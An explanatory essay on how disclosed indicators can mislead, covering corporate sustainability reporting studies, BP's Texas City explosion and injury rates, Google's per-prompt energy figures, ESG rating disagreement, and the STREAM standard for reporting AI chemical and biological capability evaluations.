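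On this view, standard-setters need to agree, topic by topic, on what a company should disclose. The agreed points can then become rules that a voluntary body or a government could enforce. Kim also recommends that companies publish their data tables in machine-readable form and state precisely how far they follow a framework. GRI already distinguishes reports "in accordance with" its standards from reports only "with reference to" them.

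A simpler explanation also fits the data well. Companies may publish reports and name frameworks because that is easy, but avoid disclosing bad results because that can hurt them, even when they know exactly what good disclosure looks like. In that case, agreement would achieve little without enforcement. The GRI result also fits poorly with Kim's proposal. GRI already writes detailed requirements for individual topics, yet its adopters' text became less quantitative, though the extra tables may make up for this.

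### More indicators in Europe

Forster and colleagues collected 9,173 annual and sustainability reports by the 600 largest listed companies in Europe, dating from 2014 to 2023. They searched each company's reports for 501 quantitative indicators from the European Sustainability Reporting Standards, such as water consumption, employee turnover and the gender pay gap. For each indicator, software retrieved the most relevant passages, and a language model extracted the value and unit or reported that there was none. Across 2.88 million queries, the model found 847,835 values.

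The average company disclosed 117.8 of the 501 indicators in 2014 and 179.7 in 2023, an increase of 52.5%. In 2023 companies disclosed more than half of the indicators about their own workforce, but only 8.3% of those about biodiversity and 5.6% of those about pollution.

A value may be missing because the company is hiding something, but also because the indicator doesn't matter to its business or the software failed to find it. Most of these reports came out before the European standards applied, so the companies had not been asked for this exact list. Better extraction from newer documents could produce a false upward trend, but Forster and colleagues found a similar trend when they used only high-quality reports. The software's values also agreed closely with 212,713 values from a commercial database.

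European companies therefore gave more numbers over a period when the sentences in American reports became less quantitative. Even a single report can show both trends if its prose grows faster than its numbers. Maximilian Müller, an accounting researcher at Cologne who worked on the European study, made a similar point when he told Trellis, in response to the American study, that companies need more text to explain their methods, assumptions and context as they disclose more. He worries that hard information will become more difficult to find as the narrative around it grows.

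Müller's explanation works well for the falling share of quantitative sentences, because a carbon total needs a stated boundary and protocol, which may take several sentences with few numbers. It works less well for fluff, because an explanation of how a company counts its suppliers' emissions should be specific enough for coders to distinguish it from an ambition to lead the industry. Researchers could test his argument by labeling sentences that explain a method and measuring their share of the new text.

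Wider disclosure can also make indicators misleading. Companies' median reported emissions from their supply chains and the use of their products rose by a factor of 5.6 between 2020 and 2023. Forster and colleagues attribute most of this increase to companies counting more categories, because the individual categories showed no clear upward trend.

### Boilerplate in 30 countries

*Global Evolution of Environmental and Social Disclosure in Annual Reports* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2024) has the widest sample, with over 210,000 annual reports from 24,271 listed companies between 2001 and 2020. Lin, Shen and colleagues picked out sentences about environmental and social matters using a dictionary of words from the main reporting frameworks and words with similar meanings found by software.

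*Environmental and Social Disclosure Has Evolved Around the World* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) measures boilerplate as the percentage of disclosure sentences that contain stock phrases, and specificity as how often the text refers to particular people, places, organisations, times or numbers. It also measures how closely each company's text resembles its text from the year before.

The amount of environmental and social text grew more than sixfold, to a median of over 1,700 words in 2020. The boilerplate share rose from 3.6% to over 12.5%, and specificity fell slightly. These percentages suggest that boilerplate accounts for only a small part of the extra text, although the researchers write in a post for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, that it accounts for most of it. If a company wrote 300 words in 2001 and 1,800 in 2020, boilerplate at those shares would have grown from about 11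 words to 225, or about a seventh of the 1,500 added words. Other text would have grown more than fivefold. The calculation is rough, because the percentages refer to sentences and a sentence with no stock phrase can still be vague.

During the period, 23 of the 30 countries introduced mandatory environmental or social disclosure. Companies wrote more after their country's most comprehensive mandate took effect, but their text became more generic and less specific. Companies that adopted a voluntary framework used less generic language afterwards. The researchers note that these companies may already have wanted to improve, so the comparison is weak evidence that voluntary frameworks work better than laws.

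### The Cheap Talk Index

A vague description of last year is a smaller problem than a vague promise, which a company may never have to keep. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, measured vague promises about climate. They adapted ClimateBERT, a language model trained on text about climate, to recognise commitments and judge whether they were specific. Their Cheap Talk Index is:

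Cheap Talk Index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

Later researchers have used a version of the index that counts both promises and statements about action as commitments. A company with 100 such sentences, 55 of them vague, scores 0.55. The index's name is a little misleading, because a specific promise can also be cheap talk. "We will cut emissions by 20% by 2040" lowers a company's score even if the company has no plan and nobody will check.

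Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World, a list of large companies in developed countries. Companies with more cheap talk had faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage. Voluntary disclosure frameworks did not prevent cheap talk. Direct pressure from investors seems to have been more effective, since the investor magazine IPE reports that cheap talk was lower at companies targeted by Climate Action 100+, a campaign in which shareholders jointly press large emitters to change.

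Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, used the index to study the EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, the law behind the European standards. They compared reports for the 2024 financial year, the first the directive applied to, with reports for 2020 to 2023 from companies in the EURO STOXX 50, a stock index of large eurozone companies. The median score rose from 0.550 to 0.592, or about four more vague commitments in every hundred. A randomly chosen 2024 report would score higher than a randomly chosen earlier one about two times in three.

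The companies also wrote more about risk. Before the directive, the typical company wrote about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks, and afterwards it wrote about the same number on each. A law can therefore make companies more open about risks while their promises become vaguer.

Bax and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they had only one year of reports under the directive and no comparison group. If reports were already getting steadily vaguer, 2024 would look worse than the average of the four earlier years even without the directive, and the American and global studies both found such a trend. Companies may also become more specific once their lawyers and staff get used to the new rules.

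### Whether wording tracks performance

Vague wording matters most if it is a sign of poor conduct. The two main theories about this make opposite predictions. Voluntary disclosure theory applies the reasoning behind unravelling to predict that companies with good environmental records disclose more and better information. According to legitimacy theory, companies with poor records write a lot, often vaguely, to protect their reputations.

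Clarkson and colleagues' 2008 study, the source of the 95-item disclosure index, is a standard reference for voluntary disclosure theory. It found that better environmental performers disclose more. The index rewards publishing data rather than having low emissions, so the scoring alone does not produce this result. Later findings conflict. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, cite Lu and Wang (2021) in support of voluntary disclosure theory, and Jiang and colleagues (2022) and Silva (2021) in support of legitimacy theory. They add that both motives can operate in the same company, which may be precise about its successes and vague about its failures.

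Hassani and colleagues studied 828 listed American companies. They used four versions of ClimateBERT to label the climate paragraphs in each company's latest report, and called a report specific if more than 40% of those paragraphs were specific. They sorted the companies into eight classes by direct emissions, and expected the heaviest emitters to make vague commitments or none.

The result was nearly the reverse. Reports were specific at 66.3% of companies in the lowest class and at all of those in the highest. Yet Hassani and colleagues list their prediction as supported, on the grounds that the heaviest emitters were less likely to set ambitious targets, which is a different claim from the one they set out to test. Some of their other figures also need care. For example, they report that 41.2% of companies wrote mainly about risk, but their count is 427 out of 828, which is 52%. The overall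 count for specificity does match its percentage.

Size may explain much of this pattern. The largest companies by market value were also much more likely than the smallest to write specifically (95.2% against 68.5%), and large companies tend to emit more. They also have more staff to write reports and face more scrutiny. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the Cheap Talk Index study, which found a link between cheap talk and growth in emissions. A large power company with high but falling emissions could write very specific reports.

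Disclosing more indicators does not guarantee a better record either. In the European study, companies with higher sustainability ratings disclosed more indicators but performed worse on the environment, even after adjustment for company size. One reason may be that the ratings compare each company with others in its industry, so a mining company can earn a high rating and still pollute heavily.

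Hassani and colleagues also tried to estimate companies' emissions from the labels on their text. They concluded that this wasn't feasible without other data on performance, because companies with very different emissions describe themselves in much the same way.

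## How an accurate indicator can mislead

Even if the prose in company reports is a poor guide to conduct, reading only the numbers can also mislead. A correct number can do more damage than a wrong one. Somebody with the records can fix a wrong number fairly easily, but people who check a correct number and find no error may then rely on it for things it doesn't measure.

### The injury rate at Texas City

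On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a processing unit after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out, while a faulty indicator showed the level falling. Liquid overflowed from the tower and shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour exploded. The explosion and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

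The refinery had been doing well by the measure BP's managers watched most closely, the recordable injury rate. In July 2004 it reported its "best ever" rate to the head of BP's refining business. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 might also be the best ever. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) concluded in its 2007 final report that the low injury rate had misled BP about process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

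Most recordable injuries come from common accidents such as falls. A refinery can prevent these with handrails and better footwear, but it prevents explosions by replacing corroded pipes and testing its instruments, so it could eliminate falls without making an explosion less likely. The formula also does not include severity. BP, unlike OSHA, included deaths in its rate but gave each one the same weight as an injury, so 15 deaths in an explosion would have raised the rate by the same amount as 15 sprained ankles.

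BP had a better measure of the danger at its Texas City refinery than injury rates. Loss-of-containment incidents there, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Three people died at the refinery in 2004. According to BP's head of safety for refining, executives considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved. CSB found a similar problem at OSHA, whose focus on workplaces with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rare but catastrophic accidents.

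A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reached much the same conclusion as the CSB. Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's finding that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety. The panel accepted that personal safety had improved significantly, so the injury rate was a reasonable guide to personal safety.

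### The indicators that followed

CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union write a standard for process-safety indicators together. The union left the drafting committee in 2009 because it thought management had too many of the votes. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 754, in 2010. It has four tiers:

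| Tier | What a company counts | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with greater consequences | Public reporting |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Inside the facility |
| 4 | Operating discipline and the performance of management systems | Inside the facility |

The basic event in the first two tiers is a loss of primary containment. API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022) defines this as an unplanned or uncontrolled release of any material, even steam, from the tank, pipe or other equipment meant to hold it. An office fire doesn't count, nor does a fall unconnected with a release. Companies divide the number of events by hours worked and include contractors in both figures. Including contractors is useful for refineries because they may be half the workforce, and they accounted for all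 15 deaths at Texas City.

Tiers 1 and 2 record harm or near-harm that has already happened. Tiers 3 and 4 are supposed to give earlier warning, but outsiders can't compare companies on them. Keim, who testified for API, explained that organisations can compare themselves on an indicator only if it has a precise definition. The standard provides such definitions for Tiers 1 and 2. In its *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, CSB objected that Tiers 3 and 4 were not standardised and the requirements to publish them were vague. API's *Recommended Practice 754* page still describes Tiers 3 and 4 as intended for internal use.

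CSB closed its recommendation in October 2022, after API issued a third edition of its standard that made severity weighting of events mandatory. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the drafting committee still had no regulators, community leaders or environmental groups, but the board accepted the standard as an adequate alternative to what it had asked for.

Better indicators might not have saved the people at Texas City, because BP was already counting losses of containment. But if that count had been public, someone outside the company could have asked why it had risen by half.

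### What a prompt costs

Injury rates and release counts measure different things, but two accurate figures can disagree even when they measure the same thing, if their boundaries differ. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The paper, written by Google employees, reports that in May 2025 the median text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, about as much as nine seconds of television. The prompt also caused emissions equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water.

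They calculated the energy in two ways:

| Source of energy use | Google's method (Wh) | Narrower method (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 | Not counted |
| Idle machines kept ready for use | 0.02 | Not counted |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 | Not counted |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The narrower method, which resembles earlier laboratory benchmarks, counts only the chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Google could have published that method's figure of 0.10 without an arithmetical error, so it deserves some credit for choosing the larger figure.

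The wider boundary still leaves out model training, data storage, networks outside Google's data centres and the user's device. Google excludes the external networks and devices because it doesn't control them, and leaves training to future work. The figure also covers only text, so it can't be used to estimate the impact of generating a video. These exclusions make sense for engineers who want to make the service more efficient. They matter more to someone who wants to know the environmental impact of AI, because a model has to be trained before anyone can use it.

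A critic could also object to how Google counts carbon. The grids that supply its data centres emitted an average of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2024. Google subtracts 251 grams for the clean energy it bought, which leaves 94. At that rate, a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh causes about 0.023 grams of emissions, and Google adds 0.010, mostly for manufacturing the hardware, to get 0.03. Without the subtraction, the same prompt causes about 0.09 grams. Both methods are recognised, and Elsworth and colleagues state which one they used, but someone who reads only the headline figure would not know that the choice changes it by a factor of almost three.

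The water figure covers cooling at the data centres but not the water that power stations evaporate to generate the electricity. Elsworth and colleagues contrast their 0.26 millilitres with the 45 millilitres that the French developer Mistral reported for a typical response from its assistant. But Mistral's figure comes from a lifecycle assessment, which normally counts water used well beyond a data centre's cooling system, so some of the gap is probably a difference in what was counted rather than in efficiency.

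To calculate its median energy per prompt, Google ranked its models by average energy per prompt, found the one that served the middle prompt, and reported that model's average. It chose the median because a few very demanding prompts can distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical prompt but useless for calculating total energy. Suppose 90 of every 100 prompts use 0.24 Wh and the other 10 use 5 Wh. The median is 0.24 Wh and the mean is about 0.72 Wh, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts misses two-thirds of the energy.

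Google also reports that the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. If the mean fell by as much and people sent 50 times as many prompts, total energy use would still have risen by half.

Other developers' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 Wh, but he didn't say what that figure included or how it was measured. Gemini looks about 30% more efficient, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether it is. Even researchers who publish their methods can get very different results. Two groups measured energy per prompt for the same openly available model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and their results differed by a factor of six.

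### Whose 12%?

In impact reports, a company or charity usually wants to take credit for a change as well as record it. Suppose a charity runs a job-training programme and reports that its clients' incomes rose by 12% in a year, and payslips confirm the figure. Over the same year, incomes rose by 9% in a comparison group of similar people who didn't take the course, perhaps because the local economy was growing. The charity can credit its programme with at most 3 percentage points of the 12, and only if the groups are comparable.

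People who sign up for training often differ from those in the comparison group, so comparing the two can overstate or understate the programme's effect. Suppose the trainees' incomes rose by 12%. If they were more ambitious than the comparison group, their incomes might have risen by 11% without any help, and the programme would have added only 1 point. If they had been out of work for longer, their incomes might have risen by only 6% without the course, and the true effect would be 6 points. Allocating places by lottery deals with much of this problem, because chance then decides who gets the training.

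Leaving out dropouts can be enough to make an ineffective programme look effective. Suppose 1,000 people start the course and 700 finish. The finishers' incomes rise by an average of 12% and the dropouts' by 2%. The average rise for everyone who started is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2, or 9%, the same as in the comparison group. The claim "Our graduates' incomes rose by 12%" would be true even though the programme had no measurable effect.

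The number of people matters too, because individual incomes vary a lot from year to year. If changes in income have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 2,000 people in each group, the interval would run from about 1.8 to 4.2 points.

A training programme can also harm the comparison group. If ten trainees fill an employer's ten vacancies, ten other people stay unemployed. The difference in employment between the groups then overstates what the training did for the town.

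### Bonuses and Goodhart's law

People also respond to being measured. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this in 1991. In its simplest form, an employee divides effort between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them.

Suppose a refinery manager puts effort *a* into preventing falls, which show up in the injury rate, and effort *b* into maintaining equipment, which no indicator captures. The company pays a bonus of *s* for each unit of *a*. The manager chooses *a* and *b* to maximise:

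(6 + *s*)*a* + 6*b* − ½(*a*² + *b*²) − ½*ab*

The 6s represent the manager's own satisfaction from doing each job well. The squared terms make each task more tiring the more the manager does of it. The last term makes work on either task more tiring if the manager is already busy with the other. At the best choice, an extra unit of effort on either task brings exactly as much satisfaction and bonus as it costs in fatigue:

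6 + *s* = *a* + ½*b*

6 = *b* + ½*a*

Now suppose that effort on equipment is worth three times as much to the company as effort on falls:

| Bonus *s* | Effort on falls (*a*) | Effort on equipment (*b*) | Value to the company (*a* + 3*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Each increase in the bonus improves the injury rate, but the company loses value even before it pays the bonus. The last term in the manager's formula causes this harm. Without it, the manager would put 6 units into equipment whatever the bonus, and rewarding fall prevention would be harmless.

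Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes measurement error and employees who dislike risk. In this model, a company may do better to pay a fixed salary than to reward the measurable part of a job. It can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. A published indicator can have the same effect as a bonus if investors or newspapers reward companies for improving it.

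Texas City provides some evidence for the model. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of its process-safety action items, such as repairs and follow-up to investigations, on schedule. In 2003 BP removed this measure from the bonus formula, and by 2004 the rate had dropped to 79%, below the 90% target. The refinery's process-safety manager linked the fall to this change. Budgets and managers were changing too, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the bonus. But consultants who surveyed the refinery shortly before the explosion heard a similar explanation, that personal safety got more attention because it counted for or against managers during their time in the job, whereas the consequences of neglected equipment might come later, under somebody else.

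Restoring the measure to the bonus formula might have raised the completion rate without getting more safety work done. CSB found that staff at Texas City often marked safety tasks as complete when they hadn't done them. For example, they signed off an analysis of where to put office trailers without significantly studying the hazards, and everyone who died was in or near those trailers.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, he observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. That is not always true, since personal safety at BP did improve while managers were pursuing a lower injury rate. But the injury count may also have become less reliable. The refinery's business plan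 for 2005 warned that it was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences", so the best-ever record may partly reflect unreported incidents.

### Twenty years without an accident

A company might report, "We have operated for 20 years without a major accident." This claim is precise and easy to check, but it is weak evidence of safety.

If accidents happen independently at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance of none in *n* years is e^(−*rn*). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

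e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

*rn* = 3.0

*r* = 3/*n*

Twenty years without a major accident show, with 95% confidence, only that a plant's rate of major accidents is below about 0.15 a year, or one every seven years. The plant may be far safer than that, but its record can't establish it. A plant that averages one major accident per century has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, and a plant five times as dangerous still has a 37% chance.

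To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand years, a company would need 3,000 years without an accident. An industry with 150 plants could accumulate them in two decades, provided that the plants are similar and none has deteriorated. The second condition is hard to assume for an old refinery with a shrinking maintenance budget. A clean record can also encourage deterioration. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which Baker led, warned that people can become complacent and "forget to be afraid" as time passes without an accident.

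API's public indicators have the same problem. CSB objected that most individual sites, and possibly most companies, would have too few Tier 1 and Tier 2 events for the figures to be informative. API requires only that an indicator be statistically valid for at least one of three levels: the industry, the company or the facility. An indicator can therefore meet the standard while giving people who live near a refinery almost no information about it.

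Smaller, more frequent events are much more informative, and managers at Texas City could have learned more from two years of leaks than from 20 years without an explosion. The site's yearly count of losses of containment rose from 399 to 607. If incidents are independent, such counts typically vary by about their square roots, here 20 and 25, so an increase of 208 is far too large to be chance. Better reporting could explain part of it, though, and leak counts predict explosions only if leaks and explosions have causes in common.

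The bound applies to tests as well as years. An AI developer that gets no dangerous answer from 300 randomly chosen prompts can infer that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts of the kind it sampled. At a 1% failure rate, a million such prompts would produce 10,000 dangerous answers.

### Six ratings of the same company

Rating agencies combine many imperfect indicators into a single score, which investors use to judge a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the scores that six agencies gave to the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

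To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. They could then divide the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by the number of court cases | 56% |
| Scope | One agency considers lobbying and another doesn't | 38% |
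| Weight | Both consider lobbying, but one gives it more importance | 6% |

ESG ratings differ largely because agencies assess the same subject in the same company and reach different conclusions. Agreeing on a common set of weights for each subject would remove very little of the disagreement. If a company has low staff turnover but faces a dozen lawsuits from employees, an agency that measures turnover may rate its labour practices as good, while one that counts lawsuits may rate them as bad.

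The shares are averages, and some pairs of agencies differ from them considerably. In the table *Arithmetic decomposition*, scope explains 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI. The split between measurement and scope also depends on how broadly the researchers draw the categories. If they had treated staff turnover and court cases as separate subjects, the disagreement would have counted as scope instead of measurement. Berg and colleagues acknowledge this, but got similar results when they used SASB's categories instead of their own.

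"Aggregate Confusion", a study of ESG ratings, found that a company that scores well with a rating agency in one category tends to score well with the same agency in others. This halo effect accounts for 15% of the variation in category scores. An agency's general opinion of a company apparently affects what look like separate measurements.

When rating agencies disagree, a company can choose which score to publish. Suppose six agencies' scores differ from a company's true quality by independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 13 points too high on average, and that's the one the company has most reason to publish. Executives whose pay depends on a rating can also concentrate on the items that one agency counts and, as Berg and colleagues put it, may "hit the target" but "miss the point".

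Requiring every agency to use the same method would end the disagreement but wouldn't make the scores right. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose it because it would remove the incentive to find a better measure and lock in an imperfect one that companies could then manipulate. They do think the existing scores contain some real information, especially about how ESG performance relates to share returns.

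### What prose can do

Some of the best warnings before the Texas City explosion were in prose. In late 2004 the refinery hired the Telos Group, a safety-culture consultancy, which surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Telos reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about explosions, and contractors pointed out specific hazards that they said other plants in the area would not have had. The refinery's business plan of 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months".

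The people closest to the equipment were combining many small observations, such as a broken instrument, a rushed repair or a colleague without enough training, into a judgement about the whole plant that no injury rate could have conveyed. Nobody had defined measures for most of those things, or could have defined them in advance for every way a refinery might fail. A risk also has to be familiar before anyone can count it. For a new chemical process or a new kind of AI model, the most useful disclosure may be a paragraph about what the engineers fear and why.

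Readers also need prose to interpret the numbers. A manufacturer's injury rate might rise from 1.0 to 1.2 because its machines became more dangerous, because it bought a foundry, or because workers stopped hiding their injuries. The rate would look the same in all three cases, although the last would be good news. Google's 0.24 Wh figure would be much more misleading without the sentences that list what it excludes. When the injury rate is falling while leaks are rising, someone has to explain which matters more, because a formula that averaged the two would hide the conflict.

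The Texas City case only partly supports narrative reporting, though. The right warnings are easy to pick out after an explosion, and many refineries that never have one presumably also have memos expressing worry. The managers at Texas City read the Telos report, accepted its findings and still left the hazards in place. The warnings were also internal. Employees were answering a survey the refinery had commissioned to learn the "brutal facts", and the refinery's manager, who was arguing with head office over budget cuts, had a reason to pass on bad news. A company writing for investors has a reason to withhold it.

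A public report could have included two facts about the unit that exploded: its vent stack had no flare to burn off escaping vapour, and occupied trailers stood 121 feet from the stack's base. Neither is an injury rate, and anyone with a tape measure and permission to enter the site could have checked both.

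## How a reported number is made checkable

A test score for an AI model is harder to check than the distance from a trailer to a vent stack, which anyone allowed onto a refinery site can measure. If a developer reports that its new model scored 47% on a test of laboratory biology, an outsider would need the test materials and the same model to recompute the figure. To interpret the score, they would also need something to compare it with, because 47% could be alarming or reassuring.

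McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, specify what a developer should publish about such a score. They wrote the standard with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) that developers use to find out whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories:

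| Category | What the developer has to report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would point to it, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | How many questions there are and in what form, who wrote the answer key, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | The version tested, the safeguards switched on, and how the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability |
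| Model performance | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How well people did on the same test, or some other comparison |
| Results interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider it, and any disagreements |

A developer gets half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking. Everything has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that its report leaves out, even if the benchmark's original paper includes them. This rule saves every reader from having to look for the same missing figures, though it seems harsh.

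STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test. A developer could get full marks for a badly flawed test if its report let readers see the flaws.

### From the danger to the answer key

A developer first has to state whom it is worried about and what a model might do for them. Testing whether a model can help people with little scientific training is different from testing whether it can help an expert, and the same score may be reassuring on one test but not the other. The developer also has to explain why the test is a fair stand-in for the real task and publish at least one question with an answer. It can black out the dangerous parts, since the example is meant to show readers how hard the questions are.

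The construction criteria cover the rules that turn answers into a score. One of STREAM's sample texts gives readers much more detail than "experts validated the test" would. In it, two microbiologists write the marking scheme, two others check it independently, and the developer then drops the five questions on which the experts disagreed.

If people mark the answers, the developer has to report how well the markers agreed, and for full credit it needs a suitable statistic. Simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose two markers each reject 90% of answers at random. They will agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that STREAM accepts, corrects for this:

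kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the markers actually agree on 91% of answers, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, so their agreement is much less impressive than 91% makes it seem.

Many developers use a language model to mark the answers because experts are slow and expensive. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which such markers were biased towards models from their own family. Developers therefore have to name the marking model and state whether they compared its marks with those of human experts or another automatic marker.

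### Bringing out what the model can do

A low score may mean that a model is weak, or that the testers didn't bring out its full ability. A model with its safeguards on may score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because it refuses to answer, and that score doesn't show what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. STREAM recommends ideally testing both with and without safeguards. The version without them isn't always more capable. In two tests that OpenAI reported for an earlier model, the version with safeguards scored higher, perhaps because the training that removed refusals from the other version also did some damage to its abilities.

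A score can also depend heavily on the number of attempts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records three rules in reports from mid-2025. For cybersecurity challenges, testers counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked (pass@12). For tests of self-improvement, they often allowed only one attempt (pass@1). For multiple-choice questions on biological risk, they took the consensus of 32 answers.

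If a model has a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its pass@1 score is 20% and its pass@12 score is 1 − 0.8¹², or 93%. The pass@12 score is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and tell which attempts worked, while the pass@1 score is more relevant to one who gets only one chance or can't tell whether an answer is right.

For full credit, a developer also has to publish the time and length limits, the tools it gave the model and, if possible, examples of its prompts. Where these details could help attackers or competitors, the developer may instead give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

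### Ranges and comparisons

STREAM's sample texts describe a fictional model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% when it also gets more time and the testers keep the best of five answers. The experts in another sample text average 62%. A developer with these results could truthfully report that its model was well below expert level or slightly above it, so a reader needs all three results and the conditions for each.

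A reader also needs to know how much a score could vary by chance. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions. A model that answered 20 correctly would score 61%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 77%. Narrowing that interval to 5 points either way would take about 370 questions.

Repeating the same 33 questions ten times would show how much the model's answers vary between runs, but not how well it would do on 33 different questions. STREAM requires developers to state the number of runs and give a suitable measure of uncertainty, which they can choose. A narrow interval may therefore cover only the variation between runs.

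A developer that reports a human baseline has to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them, how long they had and what they could look up. Bored or badly paid experts will do worse than they could, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. If there is no human baseline, the developer has to explain why and offer another comparison.

Comparing a model only with earlier ones has a weakness that McCaslin and colleagues call a ratchet. If each release scores 3 points more than the last, no single report will look alarming, but ten releases will add 30 points.

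### Deciding in advance what would change the conclusion

The developer also has to state what each result would mean, preferably before anyone runs the test. In another of STREAM's samples, the developer decides that a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and requires the developer to test further.

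The lopsided rule makes sense because the test is easier than the real task. Suppose a model with the dangerous skill scores below 60% only 2% of the time, while a model without it does so half the time. A model without the skill is then 25 times as likely to score below 60% as a model with it, but a model with the skill is only about twice as likely to score 60% or higher as a model without it.

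A developer that sets its threshold after testing can choose one that its model has already passed. Even with a threshold of 60% set beforehand, a developer that hasn't said which run counts can pick the result it prefers, since the fictional model's scores of 47.3% and 63.7% fall on either side. STREAM gives full credit only if the developer states whether it registered its interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. The developer may change its interpretation later, but it should say so.

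A developer also has to report what combination of results would have led it to rate the model as more dangerous overall. One sample lists five warning signs, such as the model beating the average expert on two benchmarks, and the risk level rises if at least three appear. An outsider could check whether the results meet that rule even if they disagree with it.

### Three reports from spring 2025

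*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, and were unusually detailed for the time.

For most tests, two analysts scored each criterion separately and then settled their differences with help from a third. They sent the results to the companies for comment. The three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard.

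For their best-reported tests, Google DeepMind at least partly met 5 of 19 applicable criteria and Anthropic 11 of 23. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The companies did well on different criteria. For a virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human scores. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one company, and eight were fully met by at least one. The companies could therefore have improved their reports considerably just by adopting each other's reporting practices.

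None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues single out three of these:

- an example question from the benchmark
- full details of how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion

Anthropic described the subject of its 33-question test in general terms, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of isolated facts or planning and reasoning, which are very different abilities. An example question would help readers tell which. Publishing one redacted question would carry little risk of helping attackers or of the question ending up in the training data of later models, both of which companies may worry about.

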